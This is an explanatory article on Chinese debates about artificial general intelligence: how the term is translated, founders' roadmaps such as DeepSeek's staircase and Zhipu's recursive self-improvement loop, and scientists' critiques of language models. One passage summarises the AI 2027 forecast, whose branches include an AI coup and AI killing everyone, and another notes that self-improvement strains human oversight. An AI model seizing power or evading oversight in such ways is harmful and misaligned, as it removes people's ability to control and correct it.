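# Chinese views on artificial general intelligence, state power and jobs

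## What "AGI" means in Chinese, who speaks about it, and what they can say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Chinese company founders, scientists, economists, philosophers, military strategists and Communist Party writers disagree about whether it is near, who will gain power from it and how it will affect jobs. Many of them follow the same forecasts and interviews as people in San Francisco, but they argue inside a different political system. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic idea.

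### The basic terms

The AI products most people know, chatbots and the "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer, run on large language models, which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Superintelligence (超级人工智能) is AI more advanced than AGI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The usual explanation of how AGI could become superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does the next round. If the rounds get quicker, the result could be an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), a period of very fast progress.

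Some Chinese speakers use these ideas in exactly this sense. In a speech in autumn 2025, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba, described AGI as a system with "human-level general cognitive abilities" and said that AI would advance from there to a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". The China analyst Kyle Chan (2026) quotes the speech in Chinese and English in *Does China care about AGI?* Wu's meaning is clear, but official documents are harder to interpret.

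### Two readings of one term

人工智能 means artificial intelligence. 通用 means usable for all purposes, and its opposite in technical writing is 专用, made for a single purpose. So a Chinese reader can take 通用人工智能 as the name of a machine with the full range of human intellect, or as a description of any system that handles many tasks where older AI handled one. ChatGPT arguably fit the second meaning in 2022, but people still argue about whether it fits the first.

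The AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term as an equivalent for "AGI", which Wang's colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, give this history in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, an interview with Mercy Kuo. They think concern over the translation is misplaced. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

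In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on the "general" in general AI, the Chinese philosopher Yan Hongxiu distinguishes two meanings of the word: not limited to a single field, and similar to human intelligence. Yan argues that each places different demands on engineers, and that a system resembling human intelligence would also have to treat human biology as a whole. Another philosopher, Liu Yongmou, complains in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of AGI") that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of AGI, and that promoters oversell it to the public.

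Official documents contain the same ambiguity. In July 2017, a year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls it the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan mentions 通用人工智能 once, in passing, in a call for research on its "data-driven" mathematical models and theories. However the term is translated, the passage treats it as a topic for theoretical research and sets no target of building a human-level machine.

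On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the 24-member body at the top of the Party, published a readout (an official summary) of its meeting on the economy. In one sentence, it called on officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Fynn Heide points out that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted such systems, and reads the sentence as a turn towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. English-language reporters mostly translated the phrase as "AGI", as in the South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. Analysts at Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, used both readings in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), a note to investors dated the same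 day. They defined the term as machines that think like people and serve many purposes, then recommended smart cars, smart home appliances and elder care.

Party media usually follow a big announcement of this kind with guidance telling officials how to interpret it. This time the guidance came a couple of months later, in a *People's Daily* article that divided AI into specialised and general. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic cites the article as proof that the leadership meant systems that can do several tasks and are still in their "early stages". Chan reads the article the same way.

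The article is less clear-cut than that. Its writer called general AI "also known as strong AI" and described a system that generalises as a person does and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. "Strong AI" is a standard synonym for AGI, as in EBSCO's reference entry *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*. The state-run *Economic Daily*, which Heide quotes, also went beyond multi-tasking in its definition, which included "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Neither the readout nor its glosses mention superintelligence, self-improving machines or a date. The safest conclusion is that in 2023 the leadership endorsed broad systems over narrow ones, using a word that can also mean more than that.

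How broadly an analyst interprets 通用人工智能 can determine the answer to larger questions. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* counts local governments' 通用人工智能 programmes, which began in 2020, as AGI initiatives. Chan finds that one of them, the Beijing city government's 2023 measures, offers the usual support for computing power, data, models and applications, and uses "AI" and the supposed word for AGI almost interchangeably. Heide, reading the same city's documents, notes that officials also wanted research on aligning AI with human intentions, which fits the more ambitious sense of the term.

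The 2026 Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy to 2030, repeated the pattern. Its drafters called for the country to 探索通用人工智能发展路径. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the English service of the state news agency Xinhua, translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Commenters under a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, disagreed about whether "general-purpose" would be a better translation. The government's 2025 AI+ plan does not use the term. On the panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke cautioned against inferring from this that the government doesn't grasp AGI's importance.

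Hannas and Chang's evidence is strongest for research papers, where the writer often supplies the English term. It helps less with a single Politburo sentence that gives no English in parentheses. Even people who write "AGI" in Latin letters can mean different things by it. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, used the English acronym in 2024 for the company's goal. Across Chinese laboratories, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the working definition is "smart enough to do human work", and AGI is one long-term goal among several. In Shanghai, the owners of the "AGI Bar" advertise it as being "all about bubbles". Zilan Qian uses the bar in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* to argue that people should ask what "AGI" means and who "China" is before asking whether China takes AGI seriously.

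### Who speaks

Party bodies have the most authority but have said the least about AGI. Their outlets include *People's Daily*, the theory journal *Qiushi*, and *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. For years, Party leader Xi Jinping's fullest statements on AI came from Politburo study sessions, which ChinaTalk describes as two-hour meetings on a topic Xi considers a priority. Outsiders saw only summaries. The analyst Helen Toner noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session that the summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

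Scientists with state ties talk far more freely. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both state-backed institutions. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China at Tsinghua University in 1978, is chief scientist of RealAI, a firm that sells AI security products and so benefits when people worry about the subject. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council.

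Company founders speak most openly about AGI as a goal. They include Wu, Liang, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax. They aren't entirely independent of the state, which owned part of DeepSeek by 2026.

Academic economists such as Cai Fang, who heads China's Labor Economics Society, write mostly about jobs. Philosophers such as Yan and Liu write mostly about what the machines are and what they threaten. Independent writers include bloggers, forum users and the investor Bob Chen, whose satirical account of a "global intelligence crisis" in China in 2028 went viral. Chinese critics who live abroad can write things about AI and the Party's hold on power that mainland platforms would delete. Foreign analysts such as Chan and Heide mostly translate and interpret what all these people write.

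### How ideas reach policy

Some of this talk affects what the government does. Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, worked backwards from China's early rules on algorithms and AI to the people and events behind them, and came up with a "policy funnel" of four layers:

1. Real-world conditions. A new technology, business model or social problem creates a need for policy and limits what is feasible.
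2. Xi Jinping and Party ideology. These determine what counts as a problem and how officials should understand it.
3. The "world of ideas". Think-tank scholars, scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions.
4. The Party and state bureaucracies. Competing ministries and agencies turn some of those proposals into rules.

Ideas move back and forth between these layers. The rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, grew out of the Party's alarm in 2017 that software in news apps, rather than the Party, was choosing what people read. Then in September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food-delivery riders whose apps pushed them to break traffic laws to arrive on time. Stephen G. recounts in *China on AI Job Loss* that public outrage followed, state media turned on the platforms, and by the summer of 2021 regulators were requiring looser delivery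 times. A regulation originally meant to control the news ended up including protections for workers.

Companies shape the vocabulary too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, popularised the bland phrase "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. Ideas also come from abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese academics, companies and state media studied foreign material during the same rule-making, including New York City's algorithm-transparency requirements and a deepfake video by BuzzFeed.

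Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed these rules personally. Xi set a direction, for example by demanding in 2018 that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and left the details to others. But Sheehan was writing in mid-2023, mainly about online content. Xi has since taken a more public role, and gave a rare in-person speech on AI at the World AI Conference in 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the event, Rebecca Arcesati ranks the speech among Xi's most significant public interventions on AI. The second layer may well matter more for AGI than it did for delivery apps.

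### Reading public statements

How freely a Chinese expert can speak depends on the topic and the timing. On Taiwan, the limits are very tight. On AI, Sheehan found debate "unusually lively and open", because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had spent decades defending a position on them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that experts have considerable room to speak until the top leadership makes up its mind. After that, careful people keep contrary views to themselves, and prominent people may promote a message because they were told to, whether or not they agree with it.

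Logogram finds it unlikely that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk only to reassure foreigners, since most of the statements it collects come from Chinese-language speeches and platforms with no promotion abroad. Vanity is a better explanation in some cases, as an expert may want to look like a member of the world's far-sighted technical elite. This is more plausible the more recent and superficial the expert's engagement with the topic.

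Repetition can also mislead, because restating approved phrases is part of an official's job. When fifty offices use the same sentence about AI, that doesn't show that each holds the opinion independently. In ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a former organiser for the Communist Youth League says that by the end of 2025 their team was using DeepSeek to write more than 80% of its speeches and readouts.

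Silence is the hardest thing to interpret, and the best small test case is AI 2027, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI automates its own research, an American company and a Chinese one ("DeepCent") race to superintelligence, and Chinese spies steal an American model. Some branches include a coup against the Communist Party or AI killing everyone. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine Chinese-language media items, mostly from 4 to 7 April, and records how they handled the parts about China.

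| Item | Recorded reach | Treatment of the China material |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the tech outlet 新智元, on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Absent from the article's timeline |
| Thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Open discussion, with many complaints of anti-China bias |
| Walkthrough on the video site Bilibili | 105 views | Mostly present, without the protests against the Chinese government |
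| 46 minutes of a three-hour interview, on Bilibili | 844 views | Absent |
| Weibo post from an account with ties to Peking University | Not given | Brief mention of the US–China race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Not given | Present, with China as "East Big" (东大) |
| Post on Juejin, titled "A Science Fiction Article" | 24 views | Present, including Taiwan |
| Tencent News post | One like, one comment | One line, "China fully awakens", with a joke |
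| Post on the Yumiok blog | Not given | Absent |

The researchers think most of the gaps come from self-censorship. The forecast's website, including its coup scenario, stayed accessible in China without special software, and they suggest that censors saw little danger in the posts because so few people read them. They admit that they can't tell whether a gap came from a nervous writer, a cautious editor or an order from above.

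Nine items is a small sample, and some of them aren't independent. Several list the forecast as 76 pages long when it has 71, so their writers probably copied one another, perhaps including the omissions. The interview clip stops before the section on racing China, which could be self-censorship, but the uploader may simply have posted the opening of a long interview. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how often summaries written in other countries leave out the same material. The study does show that a mainstream Chinese article can be a poor guide to what Chinese readers know. Users in the Zhihu thread, which had by far the largest recorded audience, discussed chip controls, alignment and the race with America, while one of the country's best-known news sites ran a timeline that left out China.

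Foreigners also filter which Chinese views reach them. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), which translates a panel held in Beijing, points out that Chinese outlets translate interviews with people like Sam Altman within days, but English speakers seldom engage with Chinese experts. All three panellists had just attended an international dialogue on AI safety, where they helped draft a statement on red lines with Western scientists. One of them, Zhang Hongjiang, had worked at HP's laboratories in Silicon Valley. Logogram likewise picked its three scientists because they were among the most vocal on safety. Readers who know Chinese opinion through such people will hear a good deal about catastrophe, whereas the recurring complaint on the Zhihu thread was that the Americans had cast China as the villain.

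## Company founders who expect AGI and are trying to build it

Several of China's best-known AI founders think that large language models, with more computing power and one or two further inventions, will lead to AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has explained why in the most detail, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba expects superintelligence to follow. Others have the same goal but disagree about what today's systems lack. A few prominent founders, such as Robin Li of the search company Baidu, are much more sceptical.

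### Liang Wenfeng's ladder

Liang made a fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and used it to pay for DeepSeek. In July 2024, before most people had heard of the company, a Chinese business outlet published a long interview with him, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said that DeepSeek had bet on three areas of research that might lead to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text). He compared mathematics and code to Go because a computer can check the answers, so a system can teach itself to a high level. But he admitted that even his staff didn't agree on a roadmap.

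By May 2026 he had one, which he presented to investors in a closed meeting that lasted almost four hours. A transcript leaked in July. 姚 (2026) reports in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* that speech-recognition software produced the 42-page document and an AI tool tidied it up. It has no speaker labels and includes a warning that some names and numbers may be wrong. Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript when Fortune (2026) ran Bloomberg's story, but 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed it as genuine. The argument is therefore probably Liang's, though the exact figures are less certain.

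Liang described progress in AI as a staircase:

1. Language models.
2. Chain of thought, the step for 2025, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
3. Agents, the step for 2026, which use that reasoning to carry out tasks.
4. Continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training ends, as people do.
5. A "singularity", at which a model can do almost everything people can, including developing its own next version.
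6. Embodied AI, which could do housework and care for the elderly.

Each step depends on the one before. In the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says he expects the singularity to be a long and gradual process. He puts robots last because AI that can do research could help to build them, whereas starting with robots would be slow and difficult.

His first reason for confidence is scaling, the tendency of larger models trained on more data to perform better. He told the investors that DeepSeek had stopped at its current model size only because it had run out of chips. By his estimate, the largest models in the world use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. When people in Silicon Valley say that scaling has hit a wall, he replies that China is still far from one. This is a good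 argument that Chinese models will keep improving, because American laboratories have already shown that the gains exist, but it is a weaker argument that scaling leads to AGI.

Liang thinks the main thing AI still lacks is continual learning, and he doesn't rely on scaling alone. In Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he says today's AI can't replace employees because it can't gradually learn how an office works, as they do. A user has to give it all the context for each task, which is almost impossible. He thinks its taste and intuition are already good enough, and expects general intelligence to come fairly easily if researchers solve continual learning.

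An investor asked when that would happen, but Liang gave no date. He said that the whole world was working on it and that learning might need many techniques. His forecast therefore depends on a breakthrough that, by his own account, nobody has made. The best support for it is that the previous steps, chain of thought and agents, went from research ideas to working products within a few years.

### Other founders, other routes

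Liang has also narrowed his bets. In 2024 multimodality was one of the three. By 2026 he called it a component that matters for products but isn't part of the main line of intelligence. He has ruled out work on video generation and on world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change.

Some of his rivals are betting on these things. Yan Junjie of MiniMax believes AGI is inherently multimodal. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), wants to build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, and then give it hands and feet. The brain would use a world model to predict what an action will do, carry it out, and use the result to change itself. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds versions of this loop in the statements of many Chinese founders and scientists. In Wu's version, existing data is limited because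 it contains only what people have already expressed. Wu argues that AI will get fresh feedback as it spreads into more physical settings, and could learn to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and redesign its own architecture.

Qian concludes that Chinese thinking is converging on a slower, more physical route to AGI than the American one, though she sees no single consensus. Liang is a large exception, since he plans for AI to improve itself in software before it enters the physical world, which is close to the American order.

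Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has a more immediate engineering programme. He described it at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* provides an abridged translation. Yang wants models to learn more from each token (a word or piece of a word) and to work with much longer texts, because both make agents more capable. Moonshot's K2 model could already take two or three hundred steps with software tools in a single task. Yang also quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, to argue that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people shouldn't let fear stop progress.

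Most of these founders talk about AGI far more than about superintelligence, but some Chinese firms believe in both. In a 2025 speech quoted by Chan, Wu called AGI a "completely new starting point" rather than the end. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, spoke of superintelligence in a weaker sense at AGI-Next, suggesting that a computer's storage, programming and search, combined, might exceed people "in certain areas". Liang's singularity implies a stronger sense, because a model that matches people at nearly everything and can build a better successor would soon lead to models that surpass them if the process worked.

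### What they have predicted, and by when

The table below lists forecasts from the founders, other people at AGI-Next, and Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports Luo's prediction.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | By when | Definition used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI | Two, five or ten years (2026 to 2034), and "in our lifetimes" | None |
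| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Autumn 2025 | AGI is certain, and superintelligence will follow | No date | AGI has human-level general cognitive abilities; superintelligence surpasses people and improves itself |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Shortly before Zhipu's share listing | AGI through a loop of action and feedback | No date | None; he says Zhipu exists to explore what AGI is |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | By February 2026 | AGI through multimodal models | No date | AGI is inherently multimodal |
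| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | January 2026 | More capable agents, with AGI as the goal | No date | None |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | January 2026 | A new paradigm in AI research | 2026 | An advance in areas such as continual learning, memory or multimodality |
| Li Guangmi, moderator at AGI-Next | January 2026 | Agents that do one to two weeks of human work, which he called a common expectation | 2026 | Length of the equivalent human work |
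| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | A breakthrough in AI memory | At least a year away | Memory good enough to make AI seem like a real person |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | January 2026 | 20% chance that the leading AI company is Chinese | Three to five years (2029 to 2031) | The world's most advanced AI company |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | "Quite high" chance of the same | Three to five years (2029 to 2031) | As above |
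| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | March 2026 | "Self-evolution" will be the biggest trend in AI | Within a year | Models that improve themselves |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Continual learning, then the singularity, then embodied AI | No date | At the singularity, a model can do almost everything people can |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | September 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | No date; "still far" | AI that improves the systems that produce and run it |

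Liang is the only founder in the table who has put a number of years on AGI itself. His range was so wide that it committed him to very little, and its earliest date has passed. In May 2026, he told investors that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones that year, but that this would not yet be AGI.

American executives set much bolder timelines. Qian notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as his target for fully automated AI that builds its own next generation. Chan also finds that Chinese tech leaders don't offer such short timelines, though one senior DeepSeek researcher has warned that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years.

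### How AI would improve itself

Zhipu has published the most concrete Chinese plan for recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, the company announced that its next GLM model would train in environments built by the previous one. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. The current model produces training data by playing against copies of itself and attempting tasks. Fixed rules, test runs, other models and occasional human spot checks filter out the bad examples.
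2. Agents collect tasks from the real world and turn them into exercises. They attempt each task, write a program to check the answers, and confirm that the task has a solution.
3. The model improves the software used for training and running AI, so that the same chips do more work.
4. The next model trains on the new data and exercises, using the faster software. If it is more capable, it can do the first three steps better.

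On 17 September, Tang announced a result for the third step. In under two weeks, agents running on GLM-5.3 had roughly tripled how much work a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips could do when serving one of Zhipu's models to users. Tang wrote that "the smallest loop" now existed, because the model was improving the system and the system was serving the model.

Tang said that when the agents got stuck, it was usually because they couldn't tell why something had got worse, and seldom because they couldn't write the code. An agent that learns speed has fallen by 20% still doesn't know which part of the system is at fault, and a full test takes hours. So Zhipu's engineers built quick, lightweight checks for each part. These showed an agent whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going, and which option was faster under which conditions.

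With these checks, the agents found fairly ordinary bugs. In one case, a software lock had forced two jobs to run one after the other when they should have overlapped. Fixing it cut the overhead of moving data from more than 30% of the total to less than 1%. In another, a program was doing the same calculation four times, and the agent's rewrite ran 1.71 times as fast. According to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026), Tang regards the checks as more important than the speed-up, because any task that an agent completes in this way can become an exercise for its successor.

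Tang acknowledged the limits. People still set the goals, build the checks and review every high-risk change. The starting point was also unusually easy to improve because the chips were new to this kind of work, the documentation was poor and some basic software was missing. Zhipu can't expect to keep tripling the speed of the same chips. A faster system lets researchers run more experiments, but it doesn't by itself make the model smarter.

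*递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an *Economic Observer* essay reprinted by 虎嗅网, sets a stricter standard. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to identify its own weaknesses, propose and make changes, pass an independent evaluation, and need less human help with every round. All public examples as of July were partial by that standard, according to the essay. Zhipu's September result is partial too. The approach works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, and it is much harder to write a check for whether a research question is worth asking. *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a 虎嗅网 explainer, lists remaining obstacles including research judgement and "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

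Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight. Liang seems less worried, or at least didn't share any worries with his investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in their meeting.

Founders also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Zhang described his loop in an interview shortly before Zhipu listed its shares. Tang's September post came about a week after Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan and promised to spend 60% of it on self-improvement. Liang's meeting was part of a funding round that raised $7 billion. Talk of AGI helps with hiring too, and Liang said in 2024 that the best researchers are drawn to the hardest problems. In *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*, published by the Chinese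 news outlet 钛媒体, a working researcher calls the excitement about self-improvement partly hype.

There is decent evidence that Liang is sincere about AGI. He named it as the goal in 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. In 2026 he told investors who were about to give him billions that any full turn to commerce was very far off, and that discussing product lines with him over the previous three years would have been a waste of time. He did add that if progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

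### Catching up once the path is clear

At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, argued that China could still come out ahead if an American company reaches AGI first. He said that whenever someone makes a discovery, Chinese teams replicate it quickly and often do parts of it better, as they did in manufacturing and electric vehicles. Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before China caught up and produced world-leading apps such as WeChat.

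This argument is plausible because much of the cost of research goes on finding out what works. Yao gave the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It is technically very hard, but once others had shown that it could be done, Chinese teams were confident of working it out within months. Followers may also spend less on safety. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the economist Martin Chorzempa as saying that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

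Yao attached some conditions. China would need better lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), business customers willing to pay for AI, and more people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. He said that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems and find it hard to take on continual learning, because nobody knows whether it can be done. Liang's plan depends on a breakthrough in continual learning. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm, Yao chose OpenAI.

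The others on the panel were more cautious. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called his own 20% estimate "very optimistic". He said American companies had far more computing capacity and put much of it into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its capacity to serve customers. Tang warned that the gap with America might even be widening. People felt good about China's success with open models, Tang said, but most American models were closed, so the comparison made China look stronger than it was.

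In 2024, Liang said that the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed.

The main objection to fast following is that AI, unlike electric cars, may design better versions of itself. Chow summarises the resulting theory that whoever first achieves recursive self-improvement will gain an unassailable lead. If AI capability doubles every year, a Chinese laboratory that is always one year behind will always have half the leader's capability. If self-improvement then shortens the doubling time to one month, a one-year delay means 12 doublings, and the leader is 4,096 times as capable. To get back to half, the follower would have to cut its delay to one month. Real capabilities can't be measured so neatly, but the example shows that a strategy that works at a steady pace can fail when progress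 accelerates.

One reply is that the acceleration will be mild. Yao described self-learning as a gradual change that had already begun and pointed out that Anthropic's Claude was writing 95% of the code for its own project. Liang also expects a gradual singularity. If they are right, followers will have time to adjust, but neither gave much evidence that the change will stay gradual.

Another reply comes from Liang's 2024 interview, where he said that technology has no real secrets and that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage. DeepSeek's record supports him, though he conceded that copying takes time and money. Copying would also be harder if a company kept its best model for internal research, because outsiders couldn't use it or study its answers.

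Qian replies that Chinese laboratories have already started on self-improvement, often without calling it that. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network architectures in two days, and that it fed records of agents' work straight back into training. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", so foreigners looking for the phrase would have missed these reports. If Qian is right, these laboratories won't have to wait for an American breakthrough to begin. They would still have fewer chips than American laboratories, and so run fewer experiments in each round of self-improvement.

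## Scientists who doubt that language models lead to AGI

Many of China's senior AI scientists think that language models won't lead to AGI by themselves, however large they become. Few of them doubt that AGI is possible. Zhu Songchun, the most persistent critic, runs a Beijing institute that aims to build AGI, and in 2023 he proposed that China pursue AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme. He disagrees with founders like Liang Wenfeng about how to build AGI, and has compared China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

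### What the critics say is missing

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of ten leading Chinese scientists who think this isn't enough to reach AGI. Between them, they say that language models lack a causal model of the world, experience of acting in it, and goals of their own.

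In the text of a speech from July 2026, Zhu calls the language model a tool for matching statistical patterns, with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. A system that has read a lot about the weather will link rain with wet streets, but knowing that rain causes wet streets is a further step, because it tells you that hosing down the road won't make it rain. In an interview from the same week, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), Zhu compares the faith in scale to a student who gets hold of piles of exam papers but never learns to think.

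Some scientists object that language models lack experience of the world because they learn from text, which is a second-hand record of it. In a 2025 book, Zhu calls the language model a "brain in a vat" that can talk but has nothing connecting its words to things. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, says such models don't truly understand the physical world.

A chatbot needs someone to give it a goal. *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (肖, 2026) reports Zhu's argument that today's models have no inner motive and so can't answer "why should I do this?"

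The critics disagree about the remedy:

| Scientist | Objection to relying on language models | What they would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu and Tsinghua University | Scaling still has a long way to go but doesn't guarantee AGI | Contact with the world, and ideas from how the brain works |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | They use computing power inefficiently and don't understand the physical world | Physical laws and structured databases of knowledge |
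| Huang Tiejun, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | They learn from static data | Several senses working in real time, robot bodies and brain-inspired systems |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Their artificial neurons are far simpler than the brain's | Learning rules closer to biology, and interaction with an environment |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | They don't mirror the brain's structure or its evolution | Networks whose artificial neurons fire in timed pulses |
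| Zhu Songchun, Peking University | They have no cognitive architecture and can't reason about causes | Agents driven by values |

Most of these scientists would keep language models as one component. Tang builds them, and by September 2026 he was using them to speed up Zhipu's computers. Zhu and Zeng want a different foundation for AGI.

The first two complaints have good replies. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, argues that predicting the next word well already involves reasoning. For example, the last line of a physics solution is much easier to predict if you can solve the problem. Companies now also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that can be checked, and agents run programs, check the results and try again. This is a kind of acting in the world, though only in software. Zhu's older claim that language models can't do mathematical reasoning now looks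 wrong, since AI was proving famous open conjectures by late 2026.

Zhu's claim that language models can't become AGI depends partly on how he defines AGI. He counts a machine as AGI only if it sets its own tasks and acts on its own values. A system that left the choice of task to its users would not qualify, even if it matched people across most intellectual tasks.

In Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), Yang Yanqing and An Xu take a position between the two camps. They say existing networks still mostly fit patterns in material that people have already turned into symbols, and haven't shown that they can extract physical concepts unaided. Their proposed test for superintelligence is to give a system early physical observations but no scientific literature, and see whether it can work out the axioms of a science. This would clearly separate discovery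 from recall, but it would be much too hard as a test for AGI because nearly every human scientist would fail it.

### Zhu Songchun's parrot, crow and child

Zhu was a professor of computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, until he moved to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He explains his approach by comparing two birds. A parrot hears a phrase many times and repeats it without knowing what it refers to. A crow that can't open a nut drops it on a road for cars to crush, and learns to do this at a pedestrian crossing, where it can collect the pieces when the traffic stops. The crow has a goal, watches what cars and traffic lights do, and works out a chain of causes without being given thousands of labelled examples.

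Zhu calls the parrot's method "big data, small task". A language model trains on trillions of tokens, but its basic task is just to predict the next one. He wants the reverse, "small data, big tasks", in which an agent learns from little data because it understands how things work. In *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he lists three requirements for general AI. It must handle unlimited tasks, including ones its designers never thought of. It must find tasks for itself, which he describes with an everyday Chinese phrase for someone who sees what needs doing. Its values, rather than its data, must drive its decisions.

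The technical framework behind this has the name CUV, after its three parts. *C* is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. *U* stands for the functions that describe an agent's abilities, such as perception, language, movement and learning. *V* is the value function, which ranks outcomes and so determines which goals the agent pursues. Suppose that such an agent enters a kitchen where someone has spilled milk:

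1. Its abilities (*U*) let it recognise the milk and predict that a person might slip.
2. Its values (*V*) rank a dry floor above a wet one, which gives it a goal that nobody assigned.
3. Its architecture (*C*) combines the prediction and the goal into a plan to fetch a cloth, wipe the floor and check the result.
4. The outcome changes what it knows, and perhaps what it can do next time.

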